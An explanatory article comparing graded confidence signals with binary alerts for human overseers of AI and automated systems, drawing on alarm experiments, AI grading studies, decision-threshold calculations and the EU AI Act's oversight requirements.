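# Graded AI confidence signals and the quality of human oversight

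## What is a graded confidence signal, and what is an overseer meant to do with it?

A graded confidence signal shows the overseer of an AI system how likely it is that an output is right, or that something has gone wrong. The overseer is the person who must accept, check or reject what the system reports. A graded signal is a number or has three or more levels, while a binary alert has only two states, such as "problem" and "no problem". Psychologists have compared the two kinds of signal since the 1980s, mostly with alarms in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The comparison now also matters to people who review the work of AI models.

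If an AI system marks well over a thousand handwritten physics answers, an examiner who re-marks them all gains nothing from having the AI. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) evaluated a system in which the AI gave a confidence level with its marks and could also flag an answer for human review. On one exam, the AI's marks were closer to the official ones when its confidence was high, with a typical gap of 6.0%, compared with 17.0% when confidence was medium or low. But if the examiner had accepted every unflagged high-confidence answer without review, 87 of those 1,724 question parts, about one in twenty, would have had marks more than a point away from the official human score.

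The physics study concludes that examiners should use the confidence levels to decide what to inspect first and should keep the final say. A more drastic use is routing, where the score determines which cases a person sees at all. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a grading platform that labels its confidence in each grade as high, medium or low and lets the instructor choose how to use the labels. An instructor can let the AI mark all the homework, but for exams accept only the high-confidence grades and review the rest by hand.

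The physics grader rated its own work, which is the arrangement that takes the fewest resources. Software outside the AI can also estimate confidence. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) describes a statistical filter that compares the AI's scores with those predicted by a model of the exam, since nobody knows the correct marks at that stage. The filter also sends every answer that scores below a set mark to a human, because AI graders mark correct work wrong more often than they mark incorrect work right. The signal can also come from a separate monitor, either a conventional alarm or a second AI model that audits the first. Any of these signals may reach the overseer as a number, a colour or a word.

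### Hits, misses and false alarms

All of these devices have to separate good cases from bad ones using imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory describes this problem by assuming that the monitor reduces its evidence to a single suspicion score. The scores of good cases form a bell curve around a low average, and the scores of bad cases form another around a higher average. The curves overlap, so some good cases score higher than some bad ones. The monitor raises an alert when a score is above a set threshold. A bad case above the threshold is a hit, a bad case below it is a miss, and a good case above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

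In an experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic monitor checked containers of the finished product. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty (the base rate). The binary version of the monitor showed a red light for 68 containers, of which about 29 were faulty and 39 were fine, and showed green for one faulty container. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, was therefore 43%. Wiczorek and colleagues note that designers often accept this many false alarms to avoid misses.

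A graded version divides the same scale into more levels, called grades. Alarm researchers call this a likelihood alarm. The four-grade monitor in the experiment combined colours with words. The counts below are calculated from the alert numbers and PPVs that Wiczorek and colleagues report, with rounding.

| Colour | "The molecular weight is…" | Containers per 100 | Really faulty | Share faulty |
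|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | ok | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Yellow | potentially too high | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| Amber | probably too high | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Red | too high | 16 | 14 | 88% |

The yellow, amber and red rows add up to the same 68 alerts. The monitor uses the same evidence as before, but its alerts now distinguish slightly suspicious containers from very suspicious ones.

How much information there is to throw away depends on discrimination, which is how well the signal separates wrong cases from right ones. One measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two bell curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and an alert carries no information. The plant monitor had a d′ of 1.7. Research on AI models more often uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is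 no better than guessing. For two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.7 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89.

Neither measure changes when someone moves the threshold or when faults become rarer, but PPV changes with both. If the plant's binary monitor stays the same but only 3 containers in 100 are faulty instead of 30, the PPV of a red light falls from 43% to about 5%. Likewise, as an AI system makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alerts its overseer receives are false, unless the monitor improves too.

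*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows the harm a moving threshold can do when the monitor is an AI. Language models audited the work of other models, and some auditors also saw a detailed trace of how the work was done. With the trace, the share of flawed items that the auditor missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but false alarms on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the auditor would catch 7 more errors but wrongly flag 105 more correct items. A human would then have to deal with those false alarms, which is the kind of work the AI auditor was meant to save.

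A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is a separate property, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer choose what to check. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written peer reviews, calls the detector's scores well-calibrated because correct predictions average 0.91 and incorrect ones 0.72. That gap is evidence of discrimination. A test of calibration would check, for example, whether about 72% of the predictions scored near 0.72 were right.

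### Red lights and high confidence point in opposite directions

Most experiments on graded signals are about alarms, where a high grade means that something is probably wrong and action is needed. High AI confidence means the opposite: probably nothing is wrong, which suggests that the overseer doesn't need to act. The findings on alarms therefore have to be reversed before they apply to AI confidence.

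An answer given with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of being wrong, but people respond to high confidence differently from an alarm. An operator who checks the equipment after a red light soon finds out if the alarm was false, whereas a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer because it came with 95% confidence may never find out, and nor may anyone else. High AI confidence is therefore the counterpart of the green light. Wiczorek and colleagues say that a green light, or silence, in theory lets operators safely stop paying attention. That was nearly true in the plant, with one faulty container in 32. The exam case had a similar rate, with 87 errors in 1,724 answers, though whether one in twenty is tolerable depends on what the marks decide.

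Studies of how people react to red and amber alarms help predict what reviewers will do with low-confidence outputs, but they are much less useful for high-confidence outputs, where the errors that reviewers miss are found. Alarm designers usually keep a single green level and grade only the alerts, while an AI confidence score also grades the outputs that look fine, which can be most of them. With *Sem-Detect*, for example, 79% of reviews scored at least 0.80.

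Some scores reflect both how likely a finding is and how certain the tool is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that reads head scans and gives the probability of a haemorrhage. The doctor treating the patient reads 95% as a warning. Someone checking the tool reads both 95% and 2% as confident answers, and scores near the middle as doubtful. An interface that shows both people the same number should make clear whether it means the probability of a haemorrhage or the tool's confidence in its answer.

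### What the overseer does with the signal, and how it goes wrong

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor what it does and intervene when necessary. They follow Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) in treating monitoring as signal detection, which makes the overseer a second detector with their own threshold. Detection works only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Their list of cues includes "valid confidence estimates", and the requirement that the estimates be valid is important.

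An overseer who receives an alert can comply with it, which means acting as if it were true. Compliance is good or bad depending on whether the alert is true, so a high compliance rate is little evidence of good oversight. The overseer can instead cross-check the alert by looking at the underlying evidence before accepting or rejecting it, which many studies call verification. Participants in the chemical plant study could not cross-check, because they had only the light and its message to go on and five seconds to order a repair or let the container pass.

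Cross-checking helps only if the evidence could reveal the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and read the agents' output, so a count of their checks would have made the oversight look good, but none of these checks produced the evidence that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

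Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) illustrates it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) with a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Over-reliance, strictly defined, is doing worse with an aid than without it on the cases where the aid is wrong. To show it, a researcher needs to know how the same or similar people do on those cases unaided. If the only comparison is with cases where the AI was right, a fall in accuracy could also mean that the cases the AI got wrong are harder for people too.

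People can also err by ignoring the signal. In the cry-wolf effect, an overseer learns from many false alerts to respond late or not at all. Wiczorek and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this effect appeared once PPV dropped below about one half. In alarm fatigue, an overseer responds less because the alerts are numerous and often irrelevant. The two usually occur together but have different remedies. If a hospital monitor accurately reports a patient's low oxygen reading 40 times in a shift, and the nurse needs to act on only two of those reports, better accuracy will not make the other 38 less tiring.

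### Where the graded alarm came from

The idea grew out of criticism of how engineers tuned alarms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed the "alerted-monitor" role, common on flight decks and in power-plant control rooms, in which a machine monitors the process and a person examines the data when it raises an alert. They modelled the pair as two noisy detectors whose evidence partly overlaps. Engineers normally set the alarm's threshold to best balance misses and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for person and machine together, because the way people monitor changes with the threshold. They proposed choosing the threshold with the human's workload in mind.

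The overseer still received only a yes or a no. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, in which the monitor estimates how probable an event is and includes that probability in the alert. They tested it as a colour code and as synthetic speech. Participants did a tracking task while using the alarm to help them judge whether four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. The results for attention were encouraging, and later researchers used the design in the plant simulations described above.

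### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming one of these psychological failures. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret and override the output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias in the Act. They also see a mismatch, because the provider must enable awareness of the bias, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload and training, which affect it. The article's requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses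 that the Act lists as high-risk, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Most of the technical standards explaining how to comply were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

Article 14 does not mention confidence scores, but the EDPS recommends that automated systems give operators these scores to help them judge how reliable an output is. It also suggests showing radiologists the AI's confidence as one possible safeguard against automation bias. Both points come from guidance that the EDPS says does not offer any legal interpretation.

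## When can a graded signal beat a yes-or-no alert?

A graded signal can't hurt an ideal overseer, who can treat two grades as one. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) makes a similar point about a language model that checks the reports of a web-security scanner, which bundles several findings into each alert. Judging each finding separately lets the model accept the true findings in an alert and reject the false ones, which it can't do with a single verdict per alert. The model loses nothing by this, since it can still give every finding in an alert the same verdict.

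The extra detail in a graded signal may have no value, because information is valuable only if it can change the overseer's decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) credits this principle to Howard's work in 1966. An operator who would repair a container on either amber or red gains nothing from knowing which it is. The value of grading therefore depends on what the overseer can do about a suspect case and on the consequences of mistakes.

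### With two actions, one well-placed threshold is enough

In the simulated chemical plant, 30 of every 100 containers are faulty. The operator can only repair a container or let it pass, and the light is the only evidence. Under Wiczorek and colleagues' rules, the operator loses 2 points for missing a fault and 2 points for repairing a good container. With equal penalties, the best policy is to repair a container whenever it is more likely than not to be faulty.

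Under this policy, an operator would ignore the lenient binary alarm, because fewer than half of its alerts (29 of 68) are true. Repairing all 68 containers would result in 40 errors (39 needless repairs and one missed fault). Ignoring every alert would result in 30 errors, all of them missed faults. That is the fewest errors anyone can make with this alarm, and the same number they would make without it.

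The three-level monitor splits the same 68 alerts into 16 alarms, of which 14 are true, and 52 warnings, of which 15 are true. The operator should now repair only on alarms, which results in 18 errors: 2 needless repairs, 15 faults missed among the warnings and one missed under the green light. The four-level monitor also splits the warnings into 18 amber (9 true) and 34 yellow (6 true). An operator who repairs on red alarms and amber warnings makes 11 needless repairs and misses 7 faults, again 18 errors. Repairing on red alone gives the same total, because half of the amber containers are faulty.

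The drop from 30 errors to 18 comes entirely from a better-placed threshold, so a binary alarm can match it if its single threshold lies where the four-level monitor divides yellow from amber. This stricter alarm gives 34 alerts, of which 23 are true, and shows green for the other 66 containers, 7 of which are faulty. An operator who repairs on every alert makes 11 needless repairs and misses 7 faults, for the same total of 18 errors.

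This is a general result. An overseer with two possible actions has to divide the suspicion scale into a part where they act and a part where they don't, and one threshold is enough for that. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the formula for placing it. The formula uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among bad cases than among good ones. The overseer should act once this ratio reaches:

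(share of good cases ÷ share of bad cases) × (stakes in a good case ÷ stakes in a bad case)

The stakes are the benefit of a correct decision plus the loss from a wrong one. In the plant they are equal, so the best threshold is where the ratio is 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. That threshold would give about 25 alerts and 17 errors at the monitor's d′ of 1.7. The stricter alarm makes 18 errors, so it is close to the best that any signal with this discrimination could achieve, however finely graded.

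It is often easier to work with the probability p that a case is bad. If a miss causes a loss M and a needless action causes a loss F, acting has a lower expected loss than ignoring when p is above F ÷ (M + F). For a binary alert, p is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) therefore argue in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that operators need to know the PPV more than the share of faults the alarm catches.

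### Checking calls for two thresholds

Most overseers have a third option, the cross-check. Suppose that checking always reveals the truth and carries a loss of k. The expected loss is then pM for ignoring the case, (1 − p)F for acting at once, and k for checking. Checking has the lowest expected loss when k is less than both pM and (1 − p)F. The overseer should therefore ignore the case if p is below k ÷ M, act without checking if p is above 1 − k ÷ F, and check in between.

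Doctors have long had a version of this rule. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Above the lower one, a doctor should order a test, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. According to Swets and colleagues, law schools do something similar with applicants. They use a statistical score to sort the strongest into presumed admissions and the weakest into presumed rejections, and the committee reads the files in the middle most closely.

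In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) proved that the same two-threshold structure is optimal for checking language model outputs. They assume an automatic score that takes few resources and a reliable check that takes many more, such as inspection by a person. If the score is calibrated, the best policy rejects outputs below one threshold, accepts those above another and sends the rest for the reliable check. For each output, this policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

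A graded signal can mark out three regions, which a binary alert can't, and the plant shows how much this helps. The real experiment didn't allow cross-checks, so suppose that each one deducts 0.5 points, a third of what participants earned for each correct order in their other task. Since M and F are both 2, the operator should check whenever the chance of a fault is between 25% and 75%. The table gives the policy that loses the fewest points for each monitor, and the points lost per 100 containers.

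| Signal | Repair at once | Cross-check | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient binary | none | 68 alerts: 34 | 32 green, 1 faulty: 2 | 36 |
| Strict binary | none | 34 alerts: 17 | 66 green, 7 faulty: 14 | 31 |
| Three levels | 16 red, 2 of them fine: 4 | 52 yellow: 26 | 32 green, 1 faulty: 2 | 32 |
| Four levels | 16 red, 2 of them fine: 4 | 18 amber: 9 | 34 yellow and 32 green, 7 faulty: 14 | 27 |

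Without a monitor, the best policy would be to check every container, at a cost of 50. The lenient alarm now reduces this to 36 by showing which 32 containers the operator can skip. Four levels do best, because the operator can repair on red, check on amber and ignore yellow. By the same bell-curve model, an exact probability for every container would also bring the cost to about 27, so a fifth or sixth level would add almost nothing.

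The three-level monitor does slightly worse than the strict binary alarm, even though it has an extra level. Its 52 warnings mix containers that are worth checking with others that are not. On average, these containers have a 29% chance of being faulty, just above the 25% limit, so the operator has to check all of them. The placement of thresholds can therefore matter more than their number. The four-level monitor saves 9 points compared with the lenient alarm, but the strict alarm already saves 5 of those with a single threshold, so just over half of the advantage comes from threshold placement.

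The size of the benefit depends on the price of a check. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of k.

| Cost of a check | Lenient binary | Strict binary | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19 | 22.5 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 31 | 32 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 53 | 36 | 36 | 31.5 |
| 1 or more | 60 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

When the penalty for a check (k) is only 0.25, it is worthwhile to check every alert, and the lenient alarm does as well as the graded ones. When the penalty is 1 or more, checking is never worthwhile, which leaves two actions and one threshold. (In general, checking stops being worthwhile when k reaches MF ÷ (M + F).) The four-level monitor beats both binary alarms only when the penalty is between these two values. If a reviewer can verify an AI answer at a glance, a plain "please check" flag may be all they need.

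Time can be a tighter limit than cost. If the operator has time for only 18 checks per 100 containers, the best use of the four-level monitor is to check the 18 amber ones, which leaves 9 errors. With the strict alarm, the operator has to pick 18 of 34 identical alerts, which leaves about 12 errors. Three levels leave about 13, and the lenient alarm leaves about 22. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that, in general, a limited number of reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before, and usually less.

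Their test case was a program that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. They counted a missed warm day as equal to 100 expert reviews, and a false alarm as equal to three. Under the act, check or ignore rule, an expert should review any day on which the chance of warm water is between 1% and 67%. With no reviews and a single threshold adjusted to these weights, the average loss was equal to 0.596 reviews per day. Sending days with low confidence to an expert reduced the average loss to 0.416, with experts reviewing 31% of days.

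Sending more days to experts did not always lower the cost. Two rules of thumb that sent 75% and 55% of days to experts cost 1.244 and 0.814 per day, both more than using no experts. The cost ratios are only illustrative, but the prediction program was the same throughout, so the differences come from how each rule chose the days to review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, adds the reviewer's error rate, r, to the calculation. Review is then better than accepting the output only when the chance of an error is above r + k ÷ M. In the plant, with a check costing 0.5, a 10% reviewer error rate would raise the lower limit for checking from 25% to 35%. The three-level monitor's warnings would no longer be worth checking, but the amber ones would.

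Reviewers may even lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues point out that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the cases under review. In one of their tests, that meant being right about 93% of the time. As AI systems improve, fewer reviewers will meet that condition, except on the cases where the AI is weakest.

Many medical tests return a number, but the usual threshold models assume that the doctor will read it as positive or negative at a fixed cut-off. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that this assumption undervalues the test and makes the range of patients who should have it look too narrow. A check on an AI's output can also return a graded result, and the overseer gets more from it by using the grade than by reducing it to pass or fail.

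### When stakes vary or the overseer knows something extra

Grading can also help without any cross-check when one signal has to serve people with different stakes. Weather forecasters have studied this for a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a model in which a user can pay C to prevent a loss of L, and should pay whenever the probability of bad weather is above C ÷ L. Studies put this ratio at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for winter road gritting. A forecaster who says only "yes" or "no" has to choose one cut-off for all these users.

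Richardson compared two kinds of rain forecast made five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast was useless to anyone with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probabilities helped a much wider range of users. The comparison somewhat favours the probabilities, because they came from many runs of the weather model and the yes-or-no forecast came from only one. But when he turned the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts at three different cut-offs, none of the three suited every user.

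The same thing happens in the plant if it gains a second customer, for whom a missed fault loses 20 points instead of 2. The operator, who again can't check, should repair this customer's containers whenever the chance of a fault is above 9%. Suppose each customer takes 100 containers. With three or four levels, the operator repairs the first customer's containers only on red, losing 36 points, and the second customer's on any alert, losing 98, for a total of 134. The total would be 158 with the lenient alarm, which is no use for the first customer, and 176 with the strict alarm, which misses so many faults that the operator does best to repair all of the second customer's containers.

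The decision may be whether to release an AI system's answer or send it to a person for review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calculates that an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong should go to a reviewer if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. If the software has data on the stakes of each case, it can adjust the threshold itself and show the overseer a yes-or-no alert. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a threshold for handing cases to a person must always be adjustable, because it depends on the stakes and is not a fixed property of the machine. A graded signal is more useful when only the overseer knows how large the loss from an error would be.

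The overseer may also have evidence that the monitor lacks. Suppose the operator can smell the containers, and a sharp smell comes from three-quarters of the faulty ones and a quarter of the good ones, whatever the monitor shows. On amber, where the chances are even, the operator should go by the smell. On red, a fault is likely enough that the operator should repair the container even if it smells normal. The strict alarm shows the same light in both cases, so the operator has to go by the smell in both and lets through some containers that are probably faulty. If the operator makes the best use of both sources, they make 13.5 errors per 100 containers with four levels and 15.5 with the strict alarm. People may not combine evidence this well in practice.

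The best single threshold can also depend on the user's own evidence. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked 47 people to correct text with a simulated spell-checker set to be more or less sensitive. The better setting depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage, so a single threshold for everyone will be wrong for some users. For the more able participants, the more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30% on the easier passages.

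Users would not necessarily choose better settings themselves. Participants in the spell-checker study were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that had worked better for them. When Botzer and colleagues let 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alarm, the students missed the best setting even though they knew the fault rate and the payoffs. They came closest when they could also see how often each signal would be right. An overseer with a graded signal has much the same task, because they must decide at which grade to act. Making that decision themselves is an advantage only if they know something about the case that the designer didn't, and can use it.

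### Why designers choose lenient thresholds

A lenient threshold is often a reasonable choice. For the plant's second customer, the lenient alarm loses 98 points, the same as the graded ones, because the penalty for a miss is so large that the operator should act on every alert anyway. Engineers call this approach fail-safe, meaning that if the system has to make an error, it should be a false alarm rather than a miss.

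When Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate AI systems to screen requests for possible misuse. It set them cautiously, accepting that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. They flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. A flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a false alarm disrupts the user less, which makes a low threshold for flagging easier to justify.

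But some thresholds are lenient because no one counted the false alarms. According to Swets and colleagues, airlines and other buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and said nothing about false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply. When real events are rare, false alarms can vastly outnumber correct ones. One detector of plastic explosives in luggage would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags, but it would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

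Fail-safe reasoning also assumes that people respond to the alerts. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest trace of smoke. If its owners learn to ignore it, they are in more danger than they would be with a less sensitive one. Sorkin and Woods saw the same problem in tuning an alarm without considering how people respond to it.

Experimenters have usually tested grading by splitting a lenient binary alarm's alerts into grades, so that both versions stay green for the same cases. This isolates the effect of splitting the alerts, but it compares grading with a weak alternative. In the plant with two actions, an ideal operator would make 12 fewer errors with the three-level monitor than with the lenient alarm, but no fewer than with the strict one. Experimenters who made only the first comparison would credit grading with a gain that a stricter threshold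 could have achieved.

Wiczorek and colleagues saw this problem in their own results. Most participants who had the four-level signal ignored yellow and responded to amber and red, as if they had a binary alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) therefore ran the comparison again in *Do we really need more stages?* and gave one group a binary alarm with that stricter threshold.

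## Do people act on and check the right alerts when alarms are graded?

Zirk and colleagues made their comparison about thirty years after the first test of a graded alarm. Most earlier experimenters had found that grading helped. Their experiments also recorded how people treat each grade, which we can't predict by calculating what an ideal operator would do. The numbers need some caution because some experimenters counted a response when a person acted on an alert, and others when the person looked at the evidence behind it.

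### The first tests

Sorkin and colleagues tested a graded alarm in a 1988 experiment with four participants. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) lists the four states of the graded version as silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". Grading made no difference to the participants' main task of tracking a target. It helped them judge the numbers that the alarm was monitoring, but only when the tracking was hard. Four participants are too few for a firm conclusion, though later researchers also looked for a benefit under heavy workload.

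*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) tested 30 students, who did simulated flight tasks on one screen while an alarm on a second screen, off to the right, warned of engine trouble. The students spent half an hour with a binary alarm and half an hour with a graded one. Each alarm gave 100 alerts, of which 18 were true. The binary alarm showed "WARNING" for every alert. The graded one showed "WARNING" for 84 alerts, of which 4 were true, and "DANGER" for 16, of which 14 were true.

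Students responded to an alert by pressing a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure, and then decided whether anything needed fixing. The response rates in this experiment therefore measure cross-checking. With the binary alarm, students checked 56% of the true alerts and 54% of the false ones. These rates had to be close because true and false alerts looked and sounded identical. With the graded alarm, students checked 80% of the true alerts and 27% of the false ones. They therefore found 14 of the 18 problems with about 37 checks, compared with 10 problems in 54 checks with the binary alarm. The improvement on true alerts was larger when the flight tasks were demanding.

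The graded alarm looks good here partly because the students used the binary one badly. Under the experiment's scoring, an alert was worth checking if it had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true, so the best policy with the binary alarm was to check every alert. That would have found all 18 problems, but the students checked only about half of the alerts. Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, seems to describe the same experiment and adds that the students did better overall on the monitoring task with the graded alarm.

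In a later experiment, Bustamante (2008) varied whether people could see gauge readings before they decided. The readings helped people with a binary alarm but not those with a three-level one. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) suggest that people may already have learned nearly as much from the graded alarm as they could from checking the gauges. Even after checking, they had at least a 12% chance of being wrong, and 12% of top-grade alarms were false.

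The benefit also depends on how many of the alerts are false. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, gave 40 students an engine alarm that was right either 10% or 90% of the time. They scored how well the students chose which alerts to acknowledge, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than chance. When most alerts were false, the score was 0.77 with grading and 0.51 without. When most were true, it was 0.50 either way, because the students acknowledged practically every alert.

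The 0.51 is weaker evidence against the binary alarm than it seems, because a binary alarm will always score about 0.5 on this measure. People can't pick out the true alerts when all alerts look the same. A graded alarm will score higher as soon as people favour the higher grade.

In *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) made the comparison in a simulated drone flight with 100 students. Decisions were most accurate with a graded alarm on a system that gave many false alarms, and Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) found a similar pattern. But Wiczorek and Manzey note that in the 2009 experiment the graded alarm was no better than a binary alarm that erred towards misses. This was an early hint that a stricter threshold on a binary alarm could work as well as grading.

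### Acting on alerts without a check

Wiczorek and Manzey ran their own experiment in the simulated chemical plant before the one with the four-level monitor. They divided 60 people into four groups. Two groups had the lenient binary alarm, and two had the three-level one. Within each pair, one group could check the containers and the other could not. All participants also had to order chemicals for the plant by doing subtractions under time pressure, earning 1.5 points per correct order. They first practised on 60 containers, with a sound after every mistake, to learn how reliable each light was.

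The table shows how often people ordered a repair when they could not check. In the second experiment, by Wiczorek and colleagues, 44 students used a binary, three-level or four-level alarm.

| Signal | Share true | Repaired, first experiment | Repaired, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: red | 43% | about 70% | 56% |
| Three levels: red | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Three levels: warning | 29% | 31% | 23% |
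| Four levels: red | 88% | not tested | 100% |
| Four levels: amber | 50% | not tested | 67% |
| Four levels: yellow | 18% | not tested | 3% |

People clearly told the grades apart, acting on almost every red alarm from a graded system but on only a minority of the warnings. They also ignored more alerts in total than people with a binary alarm. In the first experiment, people acted on 47% of alerts with the graded alarm and about 70% with the binary one. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that grading moved the cry-wolf effect to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often the right decision, rather than eliminating it.

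Responses that were more often right were still sometimes wrong, because about half of the faults that triggered any alert were among the warnings. The response rates imply that people ignored about nine real faults per 100 containers with the binary alarm and about ten with the graded one. Needless repairs fell from about 27 to about 13. Wiczorek and Manzey write that both kinds of error fell, but on these figures the whole gain came from fewer needless repairs. In the second experiment, which counted the two kinds of error separately, grading reduced needless repairs but did not significantly change the number of missed faults. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that missed faults matter more for safety.

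The response rates in the second experiment imply a total of about 36 errors per 100 containers with the binary alarm, 23 with three levels and 19 with four. An ideal operator would have made 30, 18 and 18 errors, respectively. People with the four-level alarm therefore performed almost as well as possible, while those with the binary alarm would have made fewer errors if they had ignored it.

### Probability matching

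People repaired some of the containers that the binary alarm flagged and let others pass, even though the red light was the same each time. Psychologists call this probability matching. People respond to roughly the share of alerts that they believe to be true, so they respond to about 80% of the alerts from an alarm that is right 80% of the time.

Matching wastes information, though it feels reasonable. Someone who makes repairs in response to a random 29% of the plant's 52 warnings, because 29% of them are true, should expect about 21 errors. Half would be needless repairs and half would be missed faults. Ignoring all 52 warnings would produce 15 errors, all of them missed faults.

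The alternative to matching is all-or-nothing responding, where a person acts on nearly every alert of a given kind or on hardly any. Zirk and colleagues set the cutoffs at 90% and 10%, and count anyone in between as a matcher. This definition of matching is loose because it includes a person who acts on 80% of alerts that are true only 20% of the time. Zirk and colleagues cite an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek in which the share of people who acted on nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the PPV rose from 50% to 90%. Many more people ignored nearly every alarm once the PPV was below 40%.

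Matching helps to explain why a fourth level improved people's decisions when it would not have helped an ideal operator. If a share p of alerts is true, and a person acts on that same share at random, the chance of an error on each alert is:

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that the alert is true and the person ignores it, and the second is the chance that it is false and the person acts. The total is 50% when half of the alerts are true, and approaches zero as the alerts become nearly all true or nearly all false. Splitting a grade into one whose alerts are more often true and one whose alerts are less often true therefore always reduces a matcher's errors on average. In the plant, someone who matched on every alert and let every green container pass would make about 34 errors per 100 containers with the binary alarm, 26 with three levels and 23 with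 four. With the graded alarms, the participants made fewer errors than a matcher would. They avoided one or two errors by acting on every red alarm, but with four levels most of the improvement came from ignoring nearly all of the yellow warnings.

Adding more levels to a graded alarm seems to bring little further benefit. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Shurtleff asked people to identify shapes as friends or foes using a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight levels. People did better with four or eight levels than with the binary alarm, but no better with one graded alarm than with another.

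### People check the doubtful alerts and skip the top grade

The other 30 people in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could click a button to see a picture of the container's contents. Fifteen green marks on a red background meant the container was fine, and sixteen meant it was faulty. Anyone who checked and counted correctly could therefore tell for certain whether the container was faulty.

With the binary alarm, people checked 92% of the alerts and ordered a repair without checking for 1%. With the graded alarm, they also checked 92% of the warnings, but they checked only 37% of the red alarms and ordered a repair straight away for the other 63%. Sorkin and colleagues had hoped in 1988 that people would divide their responses this way. Checking warnings and ordering repairs straight away for red alarms is the best policy if the time a check takes is worth between about 0.25 and 0.58 points.

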